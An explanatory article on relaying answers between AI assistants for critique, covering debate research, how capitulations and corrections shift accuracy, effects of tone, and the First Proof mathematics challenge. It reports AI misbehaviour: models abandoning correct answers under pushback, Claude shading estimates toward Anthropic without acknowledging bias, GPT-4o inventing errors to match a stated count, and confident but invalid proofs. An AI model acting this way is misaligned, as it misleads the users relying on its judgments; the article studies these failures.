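# When AI assistants critique each other's answers through a human go-between

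## What happens when one assistant's answer is pasted into another's chat

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a written conversation. People who use more than one assistant often paste an answer from one into another, ask what is wrong with it, and carry the reply back. The relay is the person who carries the messages and decides what to pass on, how to label it and when to stop. An exchange is a series of turns in which models read and respond to one another's text, whether a person or a program carries it. A critique is a model's written assessment of an answer's errors or weaknesses.

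Researchers have explored such exchanges with and without a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would let a person judge answers they could not have worked out alone. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used no judge. They had copies of one model answer a question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked for an updated response. Three copies debating over two rounds got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote (the most common of several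 answers given separately). In a later check, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate beat a majority vote on the first answers by only about one percentage point on two models, and the result on a third was inconclusive.

The two papers had different aims, which *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes as debate for answer generation and debate for oversight. The first is meant to produce a better final answer, and the second to help a person find out whether a model's output is right and acceptable, including when the person could not have produced it. An exchange can serve one purpose and fail the other. Two models may settle on the right answer without giving the relay any better grounds for trusting it, or a critique may show the relay a real mistake that the first model then does not fix. Someone with two chat windows open probably wants both a better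 answer and a way to judge it, which makes the two purposes easy to confuse.

### What the second model receives

Suppose a person asks assistant A whether a lease allows a mid-year rent increase, then pastes A's answer into a new chat with assistant B under the line "Is this right?" B receives only that message and any instructions from its maker or the application. It has no connection to A, so if the person uploaded the lease only to A, B can't read it.

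OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source. The roles are system (OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application), user (the person typing), assistant (the model's own replies) and tool (the output of other programs). The application, not the model, assigns the roles. No role is reserved for another assistant, so A's answer reaches B under the user role, in the same form as the person's own words. B has no reliable way to tell who wrote it unless the relay adds an attribution label, meaning words that identify the writer.

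Quotation marks affect how an assistant should treat a pasted answer. Under OpenAI's spec, an instruction in plain text inside a user message carries the user's authority, while quoted text carries none. Suppose A's answer ends with "now list three exceptions". If the user pastes it without quotation marks, B may take that line as the user's request. Inside quotation marks, the line is part of the material under discussion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly says that a document shared by a user is a "conversational input" and that Claude should treat any instructions inside it as information. Both texts describe intended conduct. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the spec, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision of the spec in August 2026. These rules cover whether B should follow instructions in the pasted answer,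 but it is harder for B to decide how far to trust the answer's content. Anthropic asks for good judgment about how reliable a source is, which is difficult when nobody has told B where the answer came from.

B then writes its critique, and the relay carries it back to A, where it again arrives as a user message. A's conversation already holds the disputed answer under the assistant role, so A gets an objection to something it wrote itself, whereas B got a text of uncertain origin. Several of OpenAI's models write a hidden chain of thought before they reply, and users see at most a summary of it, so the critic sees the finished answer without the reasoning behind it. ChatGPT may also cut a conversation that has grown too long for the model to process, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

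### What the relay decides

The person relaying an answer can copy all of it, only its conclusion, or only the paragraph that worried them, with or without the original question. If they trim a critique to the objections they found convincing, it reflects their judgment as well as the assistant's. Researchers vary the amount of text in experiments. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, for instance, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models either just the answers that other copies of the same model had chosen or those answers with the reasoning attached.

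The relay gets two separate answers to compare only if B answers the question before seeing A's answer. Otherwise B may rely on A's answer, and the relay cannot tell afterwards whether it did. When several answers are pasted in one message, their order can also matter. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had a model choose among four fixed candidate answers and found that reordering them changed both how often the choice fixed a mistake and how often it introduced one.

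The relay also chooses how to label the answer ("I wrote this", "a colleague sent me this", "this is from ChatGPT", or nothing) and what tone to use, from "anything to add?" to "find the mistake". Finally, the relay decides when to stop, which shapes the result. A relay who continues until the models agree will end with agreement unless the relay gives up first, however good or bad the answer is. Stopping after one critique gives the first model no chance to reply.

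A program that carries messages handles the same matters by rules fixed in advance for every conversation. One example is AI Roundtable, a website where several models discuss a user's question. In Opper's *Are you all really talking with each other in this debate?*, a session on the site, four models from different companies say that each writes its first answer alone, and that the platform then places the others' answers in each model's prompt for a second round. GPT-5.5 said, "I only know what the platform includes in my prompt." For the same reason, none of the four could inspect the platform to confirm the description. The same limit applies when a person pastes the answers into a chat window.

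Qian's program sets many details in advance. A router picks which model replies to which earlier contribution. The other models see only the text of the reply, while each model's current answer and stated level of agreement stay in the researcher's log. Every turn comes with an instruction to be friendly, neutral or hostile, and the debate ends after a fixed number of turns. Du and colleagues used a simpler scheme, giving each copy the solutions "from other agents" and asking for an updated response. They noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", and that prompting them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

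A program that relays answers between assistants can run the same exchange on thousands of questions, then change one decision and run it again, which lets researchers measure how often each outcome occurs. A person relaying by hand gets one conversation, usually improvised, but can check the answers against the original document, such as a lease.

### Counting what changed

When a model answers a question with a known right answer, reads a message and answers again, it can stay right, stay wrong, move from a wrong answer to the right one (a correction) or move from the right answer to a wrong one (a capitulation). *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) uses these two terms; other researchers call a capitulation a "corruption" or "harmful flip".

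The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when challenged. Some papers use the term more loosely for any change of answer, and Jawaid and colleagues object that such a count doesn't separate useful revisions from unwarranted retreats. Overall accuracy can also hide this difference. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) breaks down one set of 200 debates among copies of the model GLM-4.6. The majority answer was right 76.0% of the time before the debate and 75.5% after, because the debates overturned six correct majorities and corrected five wrong ones.

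Models also change their answers without any critic. Experimenters measure this with a control condition in which they ask the same model again without showing it another model's message. Jawaid and colleagues showed each model its own earlier reply followed by three replies labeled only as coming from peers. In the control, they replaced the three replies with a plain request for a final answer. The difference between the two conditions is the effect of the peer replies.

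That difference can be much smaller than the raw count of changes. Hao and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider alone, with no message from a peer. The copies changed their answers in 37% of cases. On another set of difficult science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%, so a fair control also has to match the wording of the critique condition. Over Hao and colleagues' full set of 4,900 questions, a majority vote of the five copies was right 76.22% of the time at first. It was right 77.35% of the time after the copies had read one another's reasoning on the disputed questions, and also after they had reconsidered alone, so the gain of about a point is not evidence that the reading helped.

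Someone relaying critiques by hand rarely has a control condition, but they can easily create a rough one by opening a second copy of A's chat and asking A to check its answer without showing it the critique.

### What an exchange does to accuracy

Let *a* be the share of questions that a model gets right before an exchange, *k* the capitulation rate (the share of its right answers that turn wrong) and *c* the correction rate (the share of its wrong answers that turn right). After the exchange the model still has the right answers it kept, and it has gained the wrong ones it repaired:

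accuracy after = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This equation is only bookkeeping and doesn't explain how models behave. Reitich derives it for any added step in which a model revises or replaces an answer, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) derives the same equation for models that revise their own work.

A model that is right 90% of the time starts with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones on 1,000 questions. If its correction rate is 30% and its capitulation rate is only 3%, the exchange fixes 30 wrong answers and spoils 27 right ones. Accuracy rises only from 90% to 90.3%, even though the correction rate is ten times the capitulation rate.

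The break-even point follows directly. The exchange changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Setting that to zero and rearranging gives

*k*/*c* = (1 − *a*)/*a*

For the model above, the right-hand side is one ninth, so at a correction rate of 30%, the exchange does more harm than good once the capitulation rate exceeds 3.3%. The table holds the correction rate at 30% and varies the model's starting accuracy.

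| Accuracy before | Capitulation rate at break-even | Accuracy after, if 5% of right answers turn wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20.0% | 69.0% |
| 75% | 10.0% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 88.5% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 91.8% |

The same critic, with the same two rates, raises the accuracy of the weakest of these models by nine points and lowers that of the strongest by more than three, because a strong model has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to lose. As Reitich points out, at 95% accuracy a critic that repaired every error could not make up for a capitulation rate above one in nineteen.

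A careless critic makes this much worse. Suppose the critic objects to right answers as often as to wrong ones, and the model gives way equally often in either case. Every right answer the model gives up becomes wrong, but a wrong answer it gives up may only be replaced by another wrong one. So *k* is at least as large as *c*, and the exchange can help only a model that was wrong more than half the time to begin with. A more accurate model can gain only if the critic objects mostly to real errors or the model yields mostly to sound objections. Whether models do the latter has to be tested by experiment, and the measured rates differ enormously between models.

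Reitich tested two fairly small models on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 alone solved 83.8% of them. Reitich then had it solve the problems again with a worked solution in its prompt from Mistral, which was much weaker on this set. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral went from 34.6% to 85.2%. That is barely above Llama 3.2's unaided score, so a go-between who knew which model was stronger could have kept its first answer and skipped the exchange with almost no loss of accuracy. Both models' scores changed this much even though neither was asked for a critique and each was only shown the other's solution.

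The formula also assumes that the last answer in the exchange stands, but the person relaying the answers can choose an earlier one. Zhang's experiments on self-revision suggest how much choosing might help. On yes-or-no reading questions, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised them, and 86.0% under a rule that used features of each first answer to decide whether to revise it. Zhang calls the results for such rules exploratory, and on other tasks the rule missed most of the available gain. A person with both versions can read them and choose, and will do better than the formula predicts to the extent that they can tell which version is right.

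## Conversations carried by hand, and how tone decides whether assistants disagree

People who carry messages between assistants and publish the exchange often choose questions with no answer to look up, such as whether AI is dangerous or whether a chatbot could be conscious. Readers then can't tell whether an assistant that changes its answer has corrected a mistake or merely given in. They can see only how much the assistants agree, and that depends a good deal on what the go-between asked them to do.

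### Agreement until someone assigns sides

Richard Coyne's blog post *Manufacturing debate* (2024) records a conversation between ChatGPT and Claude that Coyne relayed by copying and pasting. Coyne opened both chats with the same warning about a future in which AI systems talk to one another. The two assistants agreed on everything, and each turn only added facts and opinions about the need for caution, legislation and research.

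Coyne then told ChatGPT to argue that AI systems talking to each other is good for society, and Claude to argue that it is bad. Claude wrote stage directions for itself (scowling, throwing up its hands, slamming a fist on the table) and demanded a complete ban on AI development. ChatGPT responded to each outburst by acknowledging the concern and recommending balance. By its last replies, it was describing the proposed ban as "a commitment to prioritizing human safety" and had mostly stopped defending its own side. Coyne complained that neither assistant had tried to find a contradiction in the other's case.

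Coyne had pasted in Claude's lines without labeling them as Claude's, so ChatGPT attributed them to "you", the user, when it summarized the debate. Coyne then revealed who had written them and suggested that both assistants had only defended entrenched positions. ChatGPT replied "You're right" and agreed with that suggestion too.

Andreas Sudmann tried a looser format in May 2025, in a discussion that How Is AI Changing Science published as *Experimental Discussion* (2025). He carried messages among Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as they discussed AI models debating one another. Each assistant received only the latest contribution, labeled with its author's name, and had to answer in no more than 15 sentences. The opening prompt encouraged them to "constructively challenge one another's viewpoints".

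Over 19 turns, the models mostly complimented one another. They spent much of the discussion recommending criticism without offering any. Grok proposed explicit challenges, Gemini suggested "integrative critique", and ChatGPT fully endorsed Gemini's suggestion. Grok raised one of the few real objections, that ChatGPT's optimism about the breadth of its training data assumed the data covered every relevant perspective. ChatGPT called the point crucial and carried on. ChatGPT also addressed itself by name three times, although the prompt had told each model to keep track of which one it was.

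But a mild question doesn't always produce agreement. In June 2026 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad talked with ChatGPT about a Ted Chiang essay arguing that AI is not conscious. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad suggested that people see minds in chatbots because, until now, only humans could hold a conversation, so evolution never gave us a defense against imitations. ChatGPT called this plausible and elaborated on it. Harnad then pasted the whole conversation into Claude, said where it came from and asked whether Claude had "anything to add".

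Claude had several objections. It argued that the evolutionary point didn't need mirror neurons (brain cells active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same), which Harnad had proposed as the likely mechanism. It also argued that Harnad's precautionary case for protecting animals seemed to imply at least a weak duty toward language models. Claude kept disagreeing after Harnad's first rejoinder and conceded after the second. Harnad had discussed these subjects with both assistants for years, and Claude could draw on stored memories of earlier conversations, so a stranger who pasted in the same text might have received a different reply.

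These exchanges differ in their models, dates, subjects and wording, so nobody can tell from them which difference mattered. Coyne's comes closest to a comparison, because the same two assistants first agreed and then disagreed. But they disagreed because Coyne had told them to, and an assistant playing a role reveals little about how it would otherwise answer.

### Three assistants questioned about their makers

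On September 14, 2026, the journalist Zev Shalev put Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on a live panel. The three models read one shared transcript and answered each other by name. They couldn't hear the clips Shalev played or search the web, so they relied on what he read out. Twice, Claude answered a question meant for Gemini. Shalev's account, *Three AIs Admit on Air They Protect Their Makers* (2026), reports that all three admitted within twenty minutes to leaning toward the companies that built them.

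When Shalev asked Claude whether it protects its own interests, it answered, "Yes, sometimes." It added that Anthropic, which made it, was preparing to go public, and that listeners could fairly ask whether its hedging came from loyalty. After Shalev complained that ChatGPT sounded corporate, ChatGPT conceded that its answer had been "a dodge in effect" but said it couldn't tell why it had dodged. Gemini said that its guardrails, shaped by Google, create "a pull toward caution".

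The quotations don't fully support the headline. Claude allowed that loyalty might explain some of its hedging, ChatGPT declined to name a motive, and Gemini talked about caution, which is different from favoring Google. The question and rebuke that Claude and ChatGPT were answering also already contained the accusation. And because the models shared a transcript, later speakers could see the earlier admissions, so the three statements are not independent.

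In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favor their makers by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favorable each reply was to the company, without being told which model had written it. A score of 0 means a model treats stories about its maker no differently from the rest, and 1 means it is entirely favorable to its maker and entirely unfavorable to the other companies. The models from xAI scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Google's scored −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

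*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used a less direct test. A user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. The company's name should make no difference, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning, much as it did on Shalev's panel, but rarely acknowledged that its estimate was biased.

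So a listener who took all three statements as admissions of favoritism would have been right about Claude, possibly right about ChatGPT, and probably wrong about Gemini. Nothing in the transcript would have helped the listener tell these cases apart.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested more broadly whether models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior. They measured how twelve models and model settings behaved in nine evaluations, on things such as giving in to pushback and lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions gave 0.28. On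 this evidence, a model describing itself is mostly repeating a general account of how AI assistants behave. "I was made by a company, so I may lean toward it" fits that account well, and any of the three panelists could have said it.

A model's confession may deserve more trust than its boast, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models understate their harmful behavior when asked about themselves. But models also confess to things they don't do. In one test from *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits, including self-promotion, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. The audience of a live panel doesn't know how prone a model is to false confessions.

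Models' self-reports can sometimes be informative. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for attributes such as price and size, then asked them in a separate conversation how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The reports correlated with the true weights at about 0.5, whereas the same models' guesses without that training did not correlate with them. Further training in accurate reporting raised the correlation to about 0.75. The models may still have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing their own decisions. The researchers could check the reports' accuracy only because they had set the weights themselves.

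A single transcript can't provide that check. Research reviewed in *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' answers to questionnaires change with the order of the options and shift toward socially desirable answers when the model can infer that it is being assessed. To separate self-knowledge from the effect of the question, Shalev would have had to ask many times in fresh chats, include some versions that invited a denial and others that asked about a rival's maker, and compare the answers with a measured bias.

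### The reasoning trace about a rival

Some assistants display a "thinking" trace before they answer, which can look like more candid evidence because nobody asked a leading question. In December 2025, Simon Willison's blog (2025) published a trace from Gemini as it reviewed another model's feedback on its code. The trace began with a complaint that the user was now "seeing other people". It described one suggestion, to remove some permissions, as a solid catch, then included a guess about the author: "This smells like Claude. It's too smugly accurate to be ChatGPT." Next came speculation that the feedback was Gemini's own and the user was testing it.

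The guess was apparently wrong. According to CryptoSlate, in *This viral “Gemini meltdown” reveals a specific illusion in AI code*, the trace came from a Reddit user who had shown Gemini what ChatGPT said about the code. The CryptoSlate writer then tried something similar. After ChatGPT criticized one of Gemini's answers, the writer asked for a harsher version and passed it to Gemini, whose trace was a calm list of planned corrections.

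CryptoSlate concludes that the tone of the trace depends on how the critique is framed. The trace sounds defensive when the critique reads like a rival's takedown, and becomes a revision plan when it reads like an editor's notes. That may be right, but the comparison rests on one run of each kind, on different subjects, and the writer had added an instruction about private thinking. The calm trace also fits the theory rather badly, since it responded to the critique that the writer had asked ChatGPT to sharpen.

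Other traces suggest the sarcasm may have had little to do with the rival. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a post on a Google developer forum, Davey quoted the thoughts the model displayed when asked for the capital of France: "Seriously? That's basic geography." No other model was in that conversation. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by AI Digest, describes a similarly superior tone in Gemini's reasoning while it worked alongside other models. A second developer in Davey's thread said the rudeness appeared only in the summaries Google displays, not in the raw reasoning. These are anecdotes about particular versions, and another participant who tried Davey's prompt couldn't reproduce the effect.

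They do note that a summarizer may have supplied some of the personality. Betley and colleagues had access to both the raw and summarized reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and found that the summary sometimes described an influence on the answer that the raw text did not. A reader who treats a displayed trace as the model's private thoughts could be reading something the model didn't write.

Gemini was sarcastic about the feedback but judged the suggestion on permissions correct. What it felt about the feedback is harder to establish. A model's tone about another model's message is separate from whether it accepts the message, though the two tend to be hard to distinguish in a single conversation.

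### An experiment that varied the tone

Qian measured the two separately. Like Coyne and Harnad, Qian used questions without a right answer, but ran hundreds of debates and deliberately varied the tone. The 50 questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international surveys. Examples include whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl and whether Ukraine should join NATO.

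Three kinds of committee debated them. The same-model committee consisted of three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The same-family committee combined Terra with two related models, Luna and Sol. The mixed-family committee combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Members debated in pairs for four replies or as a group of three for five replies.

Every member first chose an option and wrote a paragraph defending it, without seeing anyone else's answer. The replies then followed under one of three tones:

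- Friendly: look for common ground, and concede readily when the other side has a point.
- Neutral: no instruction about tone.
- Hostile: stress-test every position, including your own, and don't agree merely to be agreeable.

Qian set the tones before the debates began and balanced them across the questions, so a difference between friendly and hostile replies is an effect of the tone instruction. A conversation carried by hand can't show that the instruction caused the difference.

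The study uses five layers of measurement, lettered A to E. In Layer A, each member reports whether it strongly agrees, leans toward agreeing, leans toward disagreeing or strongly disagrees with the message it is answering. Across pairs and groups of three, members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. They reported strong disagreement in 9 of 7,797 replies. The table gives the results for pairs; its last column comes from Layer C, described below.

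| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning disagreement, hostile | Turns on which a member switched option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| Mixed families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

The neutral column is much closer to the friendly one than to the hostile one. These models mostly agreed with one another when they had no instructions about tone, as Coyne and Sudmann also saw.

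Layer B checks whether the text of a reply matches its label, since a model instructed to be hostile might change the label but write the same thing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to none of the committees' model families, rated a sample of replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions. Its rating matched the member's own label in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases, so the tone instructions changed the replies as well as the labels. But it rated roughly a quarter of the "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement, so members sometimes expressed little reservation in the text.

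### Whether anyone changed position

Layer C compares a member's chosen option with the one it held at its previous turn. In pairs, members switched on about 4% to 5% of turns. Most switches happened after the other member pushed back and the recipient reported strong agreement with the pushback. In that situation, the recipient switched in all 16 same-model cases, all 19 same-family cases and 11 of 20 mixed-family cases. When the recipient answered pushback with disagreement, it switched at most 3.1% of the time.

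This pattern is partly built into the measurement. A member writes its reply, label and current option together, and one that strongly endorses an objection to its view will usually have dropped the view. But the label refers to the other member's message, not the survey question, so a member can accept an attack on its reasons and keep its conclusion, as the nine mixed-family cases without a switch illustrate.

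One of the switches was on a survey question about whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra first chose "not a moral issue", arguing that an orientation isn't the kind of thing that needs approval. Inkling replied that people ordinarily take the question to be about people and their relationships, and that declining to treat it as moral could sound evasive. This persuaded Terra to switch to "morally acceptable". Terra had accepted a reading of the question that its first answer hadn't considered, but its view of homosexuality hadn't changed.

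A member might also become less sure of its option without switching. In Layer D, Qian checked for this in Qwen and Inkling, whose output probabilities were readable. After pushback, the probability of the option a member already held barely moved, rising by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and falling by 1.3 for Inkling. Qian also asked each of them to rate its own earlier paragraph from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), after either the other member's argument or meaningless filler of the same length. When both sides were leaning toward disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's hardly changed. So Qwen kept its conclusion but endorsed its earlier reasoning a little less.

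The largest change in these probabilities came before any debate. Once Qwen had stated its answer, the probability of the option it held rose from 45.9% to 93.0%, and Inkling's rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes this to the act of answering and excludes it from the results. In a relay, though, an assistant that has already committed to an answer in a chat may look far more certain than it would if someone asked it afresh.

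Layer E compares each member's initial option with the one it held at its last turn. The two options matched in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee. Groups of three produced no more change than pairs did, even though their debates were longer and each member heard from two others.

Qian grouped the switches by agreement label and didn't divide the final comparison by tone, so the study doesn't directly show whether hostile turns led to more switches than friendly ones. The overall switch rates make a large effect unlikely. Each tone covered about a third of the turns, so even if every switch had happened under a single tone, the rate for that tone could hardly have exceeded 16%. By comparison, reported strong agreement fell by more than 60 percentage points in every committee when the tone went from friendly to hostile.

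In a supplementary test of 300 cases from the mixed-family pairs, Qian privately told one model to argue against the message it was answering, regardless of its own view. Among the recipients of these arguments, 76.0% reported leaning toward disagreement, compared with 25.7% when the same debates ran without the instruction. But only 7.7% changed their answer, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

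### What mixing models added

Under hostile instructions, copies of the same model mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement: 71.3% of their replies in pairs were "leaning agree". Models from different families disagreed much more often, in 43.7% of replies compared with 12.0% for the copies. Someone who wants to hear objections therefore has some reason to take an answer to another company's assistant instead of opening a second window with the same one.

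But the mixed pairs switched options about as rarely as the others. Qian suggests that the members had nothing new to tell each other because they all worked from the same prompt and much the same general knowledge, and recommends giving models different information or tools, which the study didn't test. The explanation fits the one switch described above, where the persuasive reply contained a consideration the first answer had missed, though a single example is weak evidence.

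### "What do you think?" and "find the flaws"

The go-between sets the tone with every request. An assistant asked "what do you think?" may begin with its agreement and mention two reservations near the end. If asked to "find the flaws", it may open with the reservations and leave out the agreement. In Qian's university question, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys. Under a hostile instruction, Terra still attacked two of Inkling's reasons: that university is equally important for everyone and that it is a fundamental right. A go-between who read only those objections might think the two models were on opposite sides.

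Qian did not test these everyday phrases, and the hostile instruction was longer and more forceful than "find the flaws", so the effect could well be smaller in an ordinary chat. Its direction is hard to doubt, though, so a relay shouldn't treat a long list of objections as a measure of how bad an answer is, or a friendly reply as a sign that the assistant found nothing wrong.

A critical request can also turn up real mistakes that a general one misses. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research manuscripts and had two models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check claims against the results, tables and figures. The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are well behind current ones, so these rates probably understate what a relay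 would get today. Still, the near-doubling is a good reason to ask for specific checks rather than "any thoughts?" when accuracy matters.

The opposite risk is that a model will invent flaws to satisfy the request. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with known language errors and varied what the prompt said about them. When the prompt overstated the number of errors by two instead of understating it by two, a difference of four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed. In one passage with four real errors, GPT-4o found only one when asked neutrally. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and made up five more.

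Saying that errors existed, which is closer to "find the flaws", had a much weaker effect than giving a number. It significantly raised the error count for only two of the six models, and by little more than half an error per passage. So someone who asks for "the five biggest problems" will probably get five, however many there are.

A relay can easily test how the wording of a request affects the criticism. They can paste the same answer into two fresh chats, one with a neutral request and one with a critical one, and see which objections appear in both. They can also send the critical request with an answer they know to be good, to see how many objections it produces when little is wrong. Before showing the assistant anyone else's answer, they can ask it the original question. If its own answer matches the one it later criticizes, the criticism is probably about the answer's reasons or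 wording, as Terra's was. Objections that point to a particular line or a missing fact are more useful than the overall tone, because the relay can check them.

Qian's survey questions have no right answer, so the results don't show that models are good at keeping correct answers. Members may have kept their options out of good sense or stubbornness, and may have switched because they learned something or because they gave in. Qian also used only one wording for each tone, all in English. Models can be much easier to sway on questions with a right answer, as Llama 3.2 was in Reitich's arithmetic experiment, even without a hostile instruction.

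## Mathematical proofs passed between models by people

A mathematical proof, unlike an answer to a survey question, is either valid or not, although specialists may need days to check it. In January 2026, a student passed ChatGPT's argument to a system that writes proofs a computer can check. In February, OpenAI staff had ChatGPT review proofs written by another of the company's models.

### Ten unpublished problems

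The February case began when eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research and gave AI companies, and anyone else interested, about a week to solve them. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues explain in *First Proof* (2026) that they had already solved each problem in roughly five pages or less and had never posted or presented the answers, so a model couldn't look them up. Most of the problems were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a main theorem. The organizers called the round an experiment, and they asked for complete transcripts but set no grading scheme. The rules did not allow human mathematical input, according to Howlett's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026).

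Just before posting the problems, the organizers tried them on two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They used one prompt that allowed web searches and one that discouraged them, and asked no follow-up questions. Howlett reports that the models offered confident proofs of all ten problems, but only the proofs of problems 9 and 10 were correct. The models occasionally gave up, though. On problem 6, ChatGPT said it couldn't answer and offered a partial result, while Gemini claimed a proof. The table compares the problem authors' comments on the best attempts with the verdicts on OpenAI's own entry, which is described below.

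| Problem | Best attempts by the public models | OpenAI's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stochastic analysis | Cited a brief sketch on the author's homepage as if it were a full proof | Not among the likely successes |
| 2. Representation theory | Simplified the problem correctly, then relied on a function that cannot exist | First thought correct, later judged wrong |
| 3. Algebraic combinatorics | Gave a trivial construction that the question had ruled out | Not among the likely successes |
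| 4. Polynomial inequality | Followed a plan that could not work and skipped the ending | Probably correct |
| 5. Algebraic topology | Stated the right result, with a sketchy or garbled proof | Probably correct |
| 6. Graph theory | Ended a claimed proof vaguely (Gemini) or gave up (ChatGPT) | Probably correct |
| 7. Lattices in Lie groups | Relied on a false theorem | Not among the likely successes |
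| 8. Symplectic geometry | Handled each corner correctly but joined the pieces wrongly | Not among the likely successes |
| 9. Tensor analysis | Essentially correct | Probably correct |
| 10. Numerical linear algebra | Correct, and more efficient than the author's own method | Probably correct |

Even the two successes were less original than they looked. Problem 9 was a close variant of a theorem its author had published in 2024. The main idea in the solution to problem 10 had already appeared in a paper the model didn't cite.

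### OpenAI's sprint

OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) quotes the researcher James R. Lee, who says the model could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start. As training continued, it solved problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

During the week, staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They ran a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT "for verification, formatting, and style", and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI concedes that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

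The company posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14 and said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later it had reduced the number to five, because the organizers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced it that the proof of problem 2 was wrong. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT missed the error, raised it and was overruled, or never saw the proof.

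The count was still five in March. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Google DeepMind's system Aletheia seemed to have solved six problems, though experts disagreed about one. Together the two companies had at least partially solved as many as eight, so only about three problems were on both lists. Google said that no human had intervened in its attempts.

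Other participants built networks of models that talked to one another to find mistakes. Together they solved only one problem beyond the two that the public models had solved in the organizers' test. These groups used different methods and nobody ran a controlled comparison, but the result is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT's comments account for much of OpenAI's success. Howlett suggests that the companies may have done better than everyone else because of stronger unreleased models, better internal systems or undisclosed human help.

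### A second round with referees

For the next batch, in June 2026, the organizers ran every test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A solution with a mathematical error could pass only if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that they saw no need to check the correction.

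Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best single system gave passing answers to six, according to Castelvecchi in *Nature*. The organizers planned a third batch for August to October, but the October 2026 paper *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* mentions only the first two.

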